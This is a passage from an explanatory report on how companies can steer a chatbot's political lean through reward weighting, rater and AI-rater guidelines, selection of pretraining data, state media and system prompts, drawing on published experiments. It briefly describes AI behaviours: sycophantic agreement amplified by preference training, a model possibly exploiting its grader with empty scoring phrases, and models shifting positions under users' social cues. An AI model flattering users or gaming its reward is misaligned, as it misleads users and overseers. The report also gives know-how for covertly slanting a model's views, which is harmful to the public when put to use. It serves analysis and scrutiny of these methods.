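where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all answers add up to 1. Z cancels out when one compares two answers, which leaves

new odds of A against B = starting odds × exp((r_A − r_B)/β)

In the minimum-wage example, suppose β is 0.5 and the starting odds are even. The reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4. If A and B are the only possible answers, the model gives A about 84 per cent of the time after training. The chatbot's answers therefore shifted more than the raters' preference, which moved from 50 to 70 per cent. The table shows the result for other values of β.

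| β | Factor by which the odds of A grow | How often the model gives A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 0.25 | 30 | 97% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' split exactly, and any smaller value exaggerates it. At β = 0.1, even the gap of 0.12 from the stress illustration would make the model give A 77 per cent of the time. An owner could therefore strengthen a political shift by lowering β, without changing the guidelines. But a lower β also amplifies the raters' other preferences, including their preference for answers that agree with the user.

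The starting model limits what the reward can do. If the model initially gives answer A only 10 per cent of the time, the same gap at β = 0.5 raises this to 38 per cent, not 84. An answer the model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very large, so an owner who wants unusual opinions may have to fine-tune the model on examples first.

A real chatbot chooses among a vast number of possible answers, and its training stops short of the ideal. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benade and Procaccia (2026) worked out what happens when training moves a model only slightly. The model becomes more likely to agree with a user's false belief if answers that agree get a higher reward on average than answers that correct the user. The same reasoning should hold for political lean. A rule that favours well-argued conservative answers could fail to move a model to the right if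 most of the conservative answers the model writes are badly argued and score poorly.

### What companies tell their raters

OpenAI published part of its rater guidelines in February 2023, after users had complained about ChatGPT's politics. The guidance ranged from specific instructions, such as "do not complete requests for illegal content", to general ones, such as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". Staff met the raters every week to answer questions. Under the guidelines, raters were not to favour any political group, and OpenAI described any bias that emerged anyway as "bugs, not features". The excerpt covered what the chatbot should do when a user brings up a "culture war" topic, according to the catalogue entry *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*.

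The rules "avoid taking a position" and "do not favour any political group" can lead to different chatbots. A rater following the first rule has to mark down any answer that recommends a higher minimum wage. A rater following the second can give such an answer full marks if they think the recommendation follows from the economic evidence and not from a party's programme.

OpenAI's current rules are in its Model Spec, a much longer document that it revises often. In the October 2025 edition (*Model Spec*, 2025), OpenAI said that it was training its models to follow these principles, that the models in its products did not yet fully do so, and that the public version might leave out some details. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the headings of an earlier edition, several of which concern politics. The model should "assume an objective point of view", present perspectives from any point of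 an opinion spectrum, and not help with the targeted manipulation of political views.

The rule on objectivity is only a default. Under it, the model should give the pros and cons of a tax policy without a built-in stance, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. OpenAI explains in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* that users and developers can override most of the guidelines, though the company's instructions outrank those from developers, and developers' instructions outrank those from users. Developers may not present a chatbot as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda, and OpenAI can cut off their API access if they do, but OpenAI is free to rewrite the rules for its own chatbot.

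A published rule is weak evidence of how a model behaves. *SpecEval* (2025) reports an audit of 16 models from six companies against developers' published rules. GPT-4.1 complied 79 per cent of the time on average, but less often with the rule on political manipulation. OpenAI's models did better on the rule about presenting varied political opinions. The researchers suggest this may be because OpenAI had revised the Model Spec to embrace "intellectual freedom". To confirm that, they would have to compare models trained before and after the revision.

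OpenAI told Miller, a Fox News reporter, that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. The Washington Post found only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers. Both figures could be accurate, because OpenAI's appears to cover real conversations on all subjects, most of them presumably about recipes, code and homework, while the Post asked only political questions.

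Anthropic sets out its guidelines for Claude in a constitution. Early versions contained short instructions for choosing between two answers. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a 2024 article, quotes an instruction to choose the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless". The January 2026 version is a long general document about how Claude should behave, covering helpfulness, avoiding harm, honesty, human oversight and moral judgement. It explicitly discourages sycophancy.

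xAI has not published its rater guidelines, so what outsiders know of them comes from leaks. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke*, a report from 2025, draws on internal documents and on conversations with seven current and former employees. xAI calls its raters "tutors". A training document told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture", and the sample prompts included whether it is possible to be racist against white people. Grok was not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", according to CBS News, but it was also to avoid claiming that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

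The last rule resembles the one in the minimum-wage example. Its effect depends on who decides which debates have only one reasonable side. Tutors whose instructions warn about left-wing errors but not right-wing ones will probably find more cases where the left-wing position lacks merit.

The documents show what xAI wanted from its tutors but not how much the tutors' work changed Grok. The New York Times's test suggests that the effect was small at first. In July 2025, Grok without its editorial system prompt still answered much like ChatGPT or Gemini. The tutors' judgements may have been too few to matter, or xAI may not have used them to train that version.

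### Raters that are themselves language models

A company can also give its guidelines to a language model and have it rate the answers. Anthropic introduced this method in 2022 under the name constitutional AI. The model receives the guidelines, the user's question and the candidate answers, and picks the answer that best fits the guidelines.

For an owner, the great advantage of AI raters is that the rules are easy to change. With human raters, the company has to rewrite the manual, retrain the staff and wait for new comparisons, and some raters will keep applying the old rules out of habit. An AI rater applies a new rule from the next comparison on. It can also re-judge all the old comparisons, so the company doesn't have to collect new ones.

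OpenAI has built a rater of this kind, the Model Spec Ranker, which ranks answers by how well they follow the Model Spec. OpenAI found that the Ranker's rankings matched those of ordinary people about 80 per cent of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A model trained on the Ranker's judgements would therefore learn somewhat different political answers from one trained on the public's.

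AI raters also have their own leanings, which can override the written rules. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) gave three open models the full text of Claude's constitution and asked each to use it to rank the same kinds of answers. They worked out which qualities each model rewarded. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but Google's Gemma rewarded it, Alibaba's Qwen was roughly indifferent to it, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS penalised it. A company that replaces its AI rater with another model may therefore change what its chatbot learns, even if the guidelines stay the same.

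Adding instructions to a finished reward model does little to change which opinions it favors. Elle (2025) tested this in *Reward Model Perspectives*, using open reward models and questions from OpinionQA. One method put a short description of a demographic group before each question, another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third supplied a survey question in which the respondent had named the group. All three had very small effects, and most of the reward models matched the group's real opinions better without the instruction. An ordinary reward model is trained to score answers rather than follow instructions, so the company has to retrain it on comparisons made under the new rules.

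### One number for conservative and liberal argument

Gaebler and colleagues' main experiment, from September 2026, is the most direct test of how far an owner can shift a model's politics through the reward. They replaced the usual reward model with a long list of criteria, each with a weight they could read and change.

Claude Opus 4.7 first turned the constitution into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale, its source passage and notes for the grader. One item, for example, measures how far an answer gives way to a clever argument for breaking an absolute rule. Most items rarely made a difference in the experiments, so the researchers used only 89, including every item they intended to adjust.

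The first draft had a single item for political balance. The researchers split it into two, to score separately how fully an answer develops left-leaning and right-leaning arguments. With a single scale, an answer that argues both sides well would get the same score as one that argues neither. The split also made it possible to reward one side's arguments more than the other's.

The reward for an answer is the weighted sum of its scores on the 89 items. To find the starting weights, the researchers had each model rank candidate answers by the constitution, as described above, and chose the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this with an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula to lists of more than two answers. They then added a steering term, with L standing for the one number they varied:

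new reward = starting reward + (L/2) × σ × (right score − left score)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the starting reward across the political answers, so L is on a comparable scale for all three models. A positive L rewards conservative argument and penalises liberal argument by the same amount, and a negative L does the reverse.

An invented example with σ = 0.5 shows how this changes the choice between two answers. The first answer has a starting reward of 2.0, a left score of 3 and a right score of 1. The second has a starting reward of 1.6, a left score of 1 and a right score of 3. At L = 0 the first answer wins. Changing only L, from 0 to 1, lowers the first answer's reward to 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 and raises the second's to 1.6 + 0.5 = 2.1, so the second wins.

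For the test, another model wrote 2,000 questions on 25 American political topics, in roughly equal numbers with left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral wording. Most had the form "What do you think about stricter gun control?" The researchers kept seven topics, including abortion, guns, climate and race, out of training. For each of 1,000 questions on the other 18 topics, they had a pool of answers that mixed arguments differently. One answer might make a brief case for the progressive side and a strong one for the conservative side, for example. They fine-tuned the model on the highest-reward answer from each pool. They repeated this for values of L from −3 to 3, and for two extreme settings in which the political scores took priority over everything else.

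An AI judge then estimated whether liberal or conservative Americans would like each new answer better, on a scale from −3 (liberal) to +3 (conservative). All three models (Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B) moved to the right as L increased, including on the seven topics left out of training. The range between the extremes was about as wide as the range among the existing commercial and open models tested for comparison, and Gemma and Qwen reached or passed both ends of the comparison models' range.

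The side effects were fairly small. Changing L had little effect on how harmful the models' answers to dangerous requests were. Raising the reward for helpfulness made some of the models more liberal, especially the versions of Gemma that the researchers had pushed furthest to the right. Scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions stayed broadly stable across settings, though Qwen and GPT-OSS generally followed instructions less well after training than before, whatever the value of L. The researchers trained each version only once and used 200 questions per test, so small differences mean little.

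Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning on economics led to more extreme answers about ethnic groups. Gaebler and colleagues covered a narrower range of side effects and did not report a comparable test for extremism. The constitution's other criteria stayed in the reward and may have limited such answers, but Gaebler and colleagues' experiment can't confirm this.

Gaebler and colleagues also chose answers from fixed pools and then used ordinary fine-tuning, rather than full reinforcement learning, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward to score. The pools already contained strongly slanted answers, so the models never had to produce any themselves. In full reinforcement learning, a model that rarely writes conservative arguments would at first give the reward few such answers to reinforce. It might also learn to exploit the grader, for instance by using phrases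 that earn a high score for right-leaning argument but add nothing to the case. The researchers acknowledge that their results leave these questions open.

The sycophancy criterion also matters for political lean, because a sycophantic chatbot gives left-wing and right-wing users different answers. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to rate the same text for a user who liked it and for one who disliked it. A heavier penalty on sycophancy greatly reduced the difference between the two ratings in all three models, but did not eliminate it. The tests used poems, mathematical solutions and arguments, and did not involve users' political identities. If the result carries over to politics, an owner could choose a chatbot's lean and also make it more uniform across users.

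A further experiment shows how bias in raters' choices can reach a chatbot through an ordinary reward model. The researchers took comparisons in which a model recommended one of two jobs to a person, and switched a growing share of the choices to match gender stereotypes. Ordinary reward models learned the bias and passed it on to the chatbots, which also recommended films by gender stereotype, though the comparisons had included no films. With the rubric, the bias largely disappeared, because no item recorded which gender an answer favoured. The rubric would protect much less against raters' political bias, because it has separate items for left-leaning and right-leaning argument.

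### Leans that nobody ordered

Reward models can favour one side even if the guidelines don't mention politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. They had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, with each pair on the same topic and similar in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the difference was greater for larger models.

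Human raters might have brought their own politics into those preferences, so the researchers next trained reward models only to tell true statements from false ones. They used four sets of statements: scientific facts, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions, and obvious everyday facts. They removed the political examples, which made up less than 1 per cent of three sets and about 2 per cent of the fourth. They trained models of three sizes on each set, and 11 of the 12 resulting reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher.

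Both kinds of reward model favoured the left on climate, energy and labor unions, and the right on taxes. This pattern doesn't fit well with the explanation that the left is right more often. Most of the political statements were opinions, which scientific facts can neither confirm nor refute. Fulay and colleagues checked whether true statements and left-leaning ones merely share a style, such as fewer words like "not". A simple model that looked only at short word sequences reproduced the lean for the everyday facts, but not for the other three sets. The researchers did not determine the cause. GPT-3.5 may have contributed by writing the left-leaning political statements more persuasively.

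*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) defends the much stronger claim that alignment training necessarily makes models lean left. The experiments on truthfulness lend some support to the idea that this happens by default, but Gaebler and colleagues' results conflict with the idea that an owner can't avoid it. The researchers moved three models well to the right without changing the weights for honesty and avoiding harm, and the models did not become noticeably more harmful.

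The default looks different on another test. Elle put survey questions from OpinionQA to seven open reward models and converted their rewards for the possible answers into percentages. These percentages came closest to the opinions of people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with strong political ideologies, left or right, were among the worst matches. The seven models differed in how well they matched the public overall, but the order of demographic groups from best to worst match was much the same for each model.

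Two of those seven, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, were also among the three that Fulay and colleagues had found to lean left. A paired comparison records only which statement gets the higher reward, while Elle's method also depends on how large the differences are. Small differences produce an even spread of percentages, which resembles a group whose members disagree with one another, not a group of committed partisans. A reward model could therefore give the left-leaning reply a slightly higher reward on most questions and still match moderates best. In preference training, such small margins can have a large effect if β is low.

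Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that it keeps some of that model's values, which come from neither the raters nor the guidelines. The study covered ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each one scored every word in its vocabulary as a reply to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" An earlier test compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", while the one built on Llama preferred "Freedom".

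Across the ten models, those built on Llama scored words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma scored words about relationships higher. The researchers found the same difference in the two language models before any preference training. When they trained their own reward models on identical data, the difference persisted even with many comparisons.

The Llama models ranked words about fairness and authority higher, while the Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. In research on moral values, concern for care and fairness is more typical of liberals, and concern for authority, loyalty and sanctity is more typical of conservatives, so each family favoured a mixture of liberal and conservative values. The finding means that an owner can change what preference training rewards by building the reward model on a different language model, even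 with the same raters, guidelines and comparisons.

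## Selecting the pretraining data

The values a reward model inherits from its language model come from pretraining. To change them at their origin, an owner has to change the text the language model first learns from, which takes longer and costs more than any other method.

### From the open web to a corpus

Developers usually start with text that crawlers have copied from the public web. Common Crawl, a free archive of such text, held more than 250 billion pages by February 2024, according to *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Developers then strip out menus and advertisements, remove duplicate pages, sort the rest by language and discard whatever they consider unsuitable. CulturaX, an open corpus made from Common Crawl in this way, contains 6.3 trillion tokens.

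Next, the developers decide how many times to train the model on each source. Suppose an encyclopedia supplies 5 billion of the 10 trillion tokens in a corpus, or 0.05 per cent. If they train the model on the encyclopedia four times and on everything else once, the encyclopedia's share of the training data rises to about 0.2 per cent. An owner could raise a favoured newspaper's share in the same way.

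Developers also add synthetic data, which is text that another model has written or rewritten. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would run out of content for its models, but that better synthetic data would help (Rogelberg, 2025). A rewriting model follows instructions, so one sentence telling it which errors to correct can affect millions of documents.

Developers can select for political content at any of these steps, and some do so openly. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on an open model, explains why the model's developers filter Russian state propaganda out of their data. Russian law suppresses dissent from the official line on subjects such as gay rights, so Russian web pages on these subjects mostly give the state's view, whatever Russians think. That is a good reason to distrust the pages, but a filter that works by topic could also discard what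 Russian dissidents have written on the same subjects.

Filtering pages for quality can also change the mix of political opinions in the data. A typical quality filter is a small classifier that scores each page by how closely it resembles examples of good writing chosen by the developers. If they choose encyclopedia articles and national newspapers, a newspaper column will pass, but a forum post that argues the opposite case in rougher language may not. This can happen without anyone intending a political effect. An owner who did intend one could choose examples that favor certain views and still describe the result as a quality filter.

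Publishers also affect the mixture by refusing to let AI companies use their work. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned news sites often have no paywall, while the New York Times and other major news organisations are suing to stop AI companies from using their articles without payment. If the companies leave those articles out, state media make up a larger share of the remaining data.

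### The political content of OLMo 2's data

Outsiders can measure the politics of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, because the institute released all of it. In *What Is the Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Stammbach and colleagues (2025) took large samples of English documents from four stages of the model's training and used another language model to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral label included all documents without political content.

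| Training stage | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main pretraining | 4.2% | 1.5% | 2.8 |
| Late pretraining, on a higher-quality mix | 5.2% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.5% | 0.12% | 11.8 |
| Preference training | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones at every stage, but the exact ratios are uncertain. Over 90 per cent of the documents are neutral, so mislabelling even a small share of them could change the ratios substantially. If the labelling model had mistaken 2 per cent of the neutral documents in the first row for left-leaning ones, those mistakes would make up almost half of the left-leaning total.

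The higher-quality mix is only slightly more lopsided than the main corpus, but its conservative sources are quite different. Some of the right-leaning text in the main corpus comes from established publications such as National Review and the Telegraph. In the higher-quality mix, almost all of it comes from blogs, and the other sources include Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, both fundamentalist Christian sites. The left-leaning text in both comes largely from the Guardian and HuffPost. A model trained on the higher-quality mix would learn from professional journalism on the left and mostly amateur writing on the right, which might affect how well it argues each side.

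Ceron and colleagues also compared the documents with the model's answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. For each issue, they counted the documents in support (S) and in opposition (O) and calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

With 300 documents in support and 100 opposed, the stance is 0.5. The model's own positions were measured with statements from European voting-advice websites, and their average correlation with the documents' stances was 0.90. The model favoured a larger welfare state and more environmental protection, and opposed restrictions on migration.

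The model already leaned this way before fine-tuning, though more weakly. The researchers take this as a sign that the lean forms in pretraining and that later stages can only partly change it. Their evidence is consistent with that but can't establish it, because they had no version of OLMo 2 pretrained on a different corpus for comparison. The data for all the stages also leaned in similar directions on many of the issues, so a high correlation doesn't show which stage mattered most. Foreign policy is a counterexample, since the pretraining documents didn't clearly lean for or against an open foreign policy, but the model supported one before any fine-tuning.

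### How much text it takes to shift a model

An owner could make left-leaning and right-leaning documents equally common in OLMo 2's main corpus by deleting about 64 per cent of the left-leaning ones. That would remove 2.7 per cent of all documents, or around 270 billion tokens in a ten-trillion-token corpus if the deleted documents were of average length.

Adding text is just as hard at this scale. Ten thousand documents of 1,000 tokens each make up one millionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Graham and colleagues shifted GPT-4.1 with just 200 economics answers, but those answers were the only text in that round of training.

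A small set of documents can still have a large effect on a rare topic. Suppose a corpus contains a million passages about the effects of a higher minimum wage, of which 60 per cent mention benefits for workers and 40 per cent mention lost jobs. If an owner adds 10,000 passages about lost jobs, the share that mention them rises only to 40.6 per cent. But a wage law that one city is considering may come up in just 5,000 passages. If those have the same 60–40 split, adding 10,000 passages about jobs lost under that law raises the share that mention lost jobs from 40 to 80 per cent. A model doesn't count passages, so these figures are a rough guide.

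Repeating the passages also increases their influence. If the model trains on the 10,000 passages ten times, they count as roughly 100,000, and the share on the general question rises to 45 per cent. Each further repeat probably adds less because the model starts to memorise the wording, so having another model restate the argument in ten different ways may work better. The filter that removes duplicates would normally delete exact copies, but the owner can exempt chosen documents from it.

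Documents also have more effect near the end of training, because little text follows to dilute it. OLMo 2's late stage used 10 per cent of its pretraining computation. In a ten-trillion-token run, a stage of that size has about a trillion tokens, so 10,000 documents make up one part in 100,000 of it, or one part in 10,000 if each appears ten times. Developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end, which cancels some of this advantage.

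### Experiments with partisan news and state media

The first well-known experiment appeared in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). Shangbin Feng and colleagues took two small pretrained models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued their pretraining on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, the centre or the right. The models generally moved towards the politics of the text, as measured by the Political Compass Test, though most of the shifts were small. The researchers also turned these models into hate-speech detectors, which differed in how well they recognised attacks on different groups.

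Waight and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Chinese state media and a larger model, Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese text. They continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, on the same topics and from the same dates
- random web pages from CulturaX.

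They then gave every version the same English-language training as an assistant and asked it 144 questions about China in Chinese. After only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer about the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two sets had the same effect, but weaker. The original model answered that China is an autocracy, but after 64,000 scripted articles the model answered that it is a democratic country.

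Llama 2's original corpus had about 2 trillion tokens, so 6,400 scripted articles would equal about three millionths of it if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. The articles probably had such a large effect because they came last in training, dealt with a narrow subject and were in a language that was rare in the earlier data. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese. The 80 per cent figure measures how often the answers became more favourable, but not by how much.

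No AI company is known to have selected this material for its politics, but it is common in the text that companies use. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, Waight and colleagues found 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent, that shared long stretches of wording with articles the state had scripted or promoted, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so blocking official websites would miss most of them.

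State media can make up an even larger share of the text in languages with few web pages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media make up 17.8 per cent of all Uyghur web data.

The evidence on commercial models is less direct, because outsiders can't retrain them. Waight and colleagues gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic the first ten words of phrases typical of Chinese state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases word for word, so the phrases were probably in their training data. The researchers also asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared translated pairs of answers without knowing the original language of each, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable to China's government 75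 per cent of the time. On questions that were not about China, they picked the Chinese-language answer no more often than chance.

Across 37 countries, the models were also more favourable to a government in its national language than in English if the country had less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and people living under censorship may write more favourably about their government even when officials don't dictate the text. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their audits of commercial models could have an innocent explanation, but argue that state media influence best fits all their results. The results held when they repeated the memorisation test and the language comparisons on the newest models available at publication.

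### Musk's plan to rewrite human knowledge

Musk proposed rewriting text specifically for a model, unlike the Chinese government, which writes its articles for human readers. In June 2025, he announced that the next version of Grok would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge", adding missing information and deleting errors. He said xAI would then retrain Grok on the result. Axios' *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale* (2025) reported that he also asked people to suggest "divisive facts", by which he meant politically incorrect but true statements.

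A model that rewrites a corpus can pass its own political lean on to the new text. In the New York Times's test, Grok without its editorial prompt was politically close to ChatGPT. A rewrite by that version might well have kept the views that Musk wanted to correct, unless it had instructions to change them.

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that xAI launched on 27 October 2025, is the visible product closest to the plan. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to Tuquero (2025), who examined the site for the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. Fortune reported that Grok was to determine what in a source was true, partly true, false or missing. Tuquero found that many articles were almost entirely copied from Wikipedia, and that the sourcing was worse where they differed.

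At first, people suggested many of the changes to Grokipedia, and Grok decided whether to accept them. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported that by February 2026, Grok was both suggesting and approving most of them. The process then stalled. Lawfare (2026) found suggestions that had waited more than six weeks for a decision, and the Russian business site RB.ru later reported that updates had resumed after a pause that began in April.

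Even if xAI trained Grok on all of Grokipedia, a million rewritten articles of 1,000 tokens each would make up only one ten-thousandth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. They could still have a noticeable effect if xAI repeated them or used them late in training.

There is no public confirmation that xAI has trained any version of Grok on a rewritten corpus. Grok 4 came out less than a month after the announcement, too soon for xAI to have rewritten a corpus and pretrained a model on it. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. Musk called the model "maximally truth-seeking", but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described it as mainly a tool for coding and office tasks that the company had trained with the coding startup Cursor.

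Later reports about Grok's training data concern company records, not corrected history or politics. Musk told SpaceX employees that Grok would learn from their work, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). According to CometAPI, which sells access to AI models, he said in August that Grok 5 would use all the data SpaceX had produced over roughly 25 years and should arrive before the end of 2026. Constantin's *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (2026) reports that SpaceX has also discussed buying customer records from failed startups.

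### China's limit on prohibited content

China's government also sets rules for which text developers may use. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025), a national standard, took effect on 1 November 2025. Developers must check a sample from each source and may not train on that source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal or harmful". A companion standard lists the 29 risks that count towards this limit.

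These risks are partly political. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated an earlier draft as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. Its translation notes that "safety" in this context includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China.

The limit applies to a source as a whole. If 6 per cent of a newspaper's articles contain prohibited content, developers cannot use any of its articles. They may use a newspaper with 4 per cent, but they also have to filter all their training data, for instance with keywords or classifiers. Assessors then read at least 4,000 random items from the finished data, and at least 96 per cent of them must be free of the listed risks. A separate automated check of at least a tenth of the data requires 98 per cent.

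Developers who use foreign data must also include a "reasonable proportion" of domestic data in the same batch of training. The standard doesn't define "reasonable". This rule may affect a model's politics as much as the 5 per cent limit does, because Waight and colleagues found a lot of state-written text among Chinese documents about political leaders.

The 5 per cent threshold dates to a 2023 draft of an earlier technical document, which Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* describes. In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed a more explicitly political rule, which would require developers of chatbots that imitate human interaction to use datasets that conform to "core socialist values", according to GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025).

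It is unclear how strictly the authorities enforce these standards. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* raises this doubt about the stricter measures in the companion standard, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. But the companion standard supports the official registration of chatbots that can influence public opinion, which gives companies a reason to comply. It is also hard to tell how much the rules on pretraining data change a chatbot's answers, because the same limits apply to fine-tuning data.

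### The cost of a new corpus

Training a model from scratch takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens. For a model that uses a trillion weights for every token and reads ten trillion tokens, training takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations. If one processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run needs about 42 million processor-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, it costs about $83 million. With 20,000 processors, it lasts almost three months.

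Rewriting the corpus before training adds to the cost. A model needs about two operations per parameter to read a token and two more to write one, while training takes about six per token. If the rewriting model is as large as the new one and the text stays the same length, rewriting takes about two-thirds as much computation as training. Preparing the data, fine-tuning and preference training take additional time.

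Repeating only the last tenth of pretraining with a different mix of data would be much cheaper. In the same example, it would take about nine days and cost $8 million. An owner who wants to change a model's politics through pretraining data is therefore more likely to change the data in the last stage than the whole corpus.

Changing the corpus can also reduce a model's knowledge. Deleting most left-leaning documents from OLMo 2's data would remove factual reporting by the Guardian and the New York Times along with their opinions. Ceron and colleagues suggest filtering out heavily politicised text of any leaning, and cite research in which removing documents about biological threats reduced a model's knowledge of them. Similarly, a model trained on few political arguments may lean less, but it may also explain both sides badly.

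Testing the result before the run ends is also difficult. Even OLMo 2's finished base model gave less consistent political answers than its fine-tuned versions. The company can fine-tune a copy of the unfinished model and question the copy, much as Waight and colleagues did after their extra pretraining, but the answers may still change as training continues.

A company can also test a new data mix on small models first. Most ideas at OpenAI, including changes to the data mix, start as small experiments, and those with promising results go into a larger run, according to an account Willison quotes. But small models may be a poor guide to political lean. When Waight and colleagues compared answers in Chinese and English, the Chinese answer was more favourable to China's government 69 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet and 88 per cent for the larger Claude Opus. The two models may differ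 in more than size, but a slant that looks mild in a trial could be much stronger in the finished model.

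## How long each change lasts

Changing a model's pretraining data can cost millions of dollars, while adding a line to the system prompt costs almost nothing. The expensive change is worth the money only if it achieves something the cheap one can't, such as lasting longer. Contrary instructions, further training or a new model can each undo a shift in a chatbot's opinions.

### When instructions and training conflict

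A language model reads the system prompt and the user's message as one text, with markers between them, and predicts the next word from all of it. It has no separate part that decides whose instructions to follow, so developers train it to give some parts of the text priority. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) uses the term "instruction hierarchy" for the question of which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict. The system prompt usually has the highest priority, followed by the user's message, the earlier conversation and the results of searches or other tools.

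A trained tendency is the model's default rather than an instruction, so it has no place in this order. It shows when nothing in the text pushes the model towards a different answer. Suppose a model is four times as likely to recommend a higher minimum wage as to oppose one, and a strongly libertarian system prompt divides those odds by 40. With the prompt, the odds are 1 to 10, so the model recommends the increase in about 9 per cent of its answers. Now the owner fine-tunes the model to the left, raising the default odds to 20 to 1. The shift appears in every conversation without a political prompt. With the libertarian prompt, the odds are now 1 to 2, so the model recommends the increase in about 33 per cent of its answers. Part of the shift survives, but most answers still follow the prompt.

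Real prompts don't divide the odds by a fixed number, but the example is consistent with the persona experiment by Bućan and colleagues, in which the persona mattered far more than the model's defaults. A developer can write such a persona to override a political lean in the weights. A lean in the consumer app's prompt may not reach the developer at all, as with the unprompted Grok.

A system prompt is less certain to hold against a user who wants something else. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which models did much worse when their instructions conflicted, and stating the order of priority in the prompt helped little. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) compared eight models. Some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for others an instruction's position made no difference. In Google's Gemma 4 family, the system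 prompt had more influence on the larger models. These conflicts were about formatting, vocabulary and style, which a program can check, so the results may not apply to political instructions.

Users can also shift a model's answers without instructing it. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) found that models often ignore the priority of the system prompt but respond strongly to social cues such as authority or consensus. A user who writes that most economists oppose a higher minimum wage might therefore have more effect than one who tells the model to oppose it. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured political answers directly across ten models, ten topics and three countries, and found that the models' positions shifted with the user's choice of terms, politically loaded premises and stated ideology.

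A chatbot's political lean doesn't necessarily fade over a long conversation. *PoliticsBench* took eight models through four stages of role-play and scored their answers on a 200-point scale. The average change from the first stage to the last was 0.61 points, and the largest was Grok's, at 8.44. A position assigned through a persona may be less stable. *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) assigned opinions to groups of simulated people, each played by a language model, and tracked how far those opinions spread apart. Even in a control without any discussion, the spread ended at 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and only 0.14 for Claude Opus 5. The Claude characters' opinions had drifted together, so the same political persona could last much longer on one model than on another.

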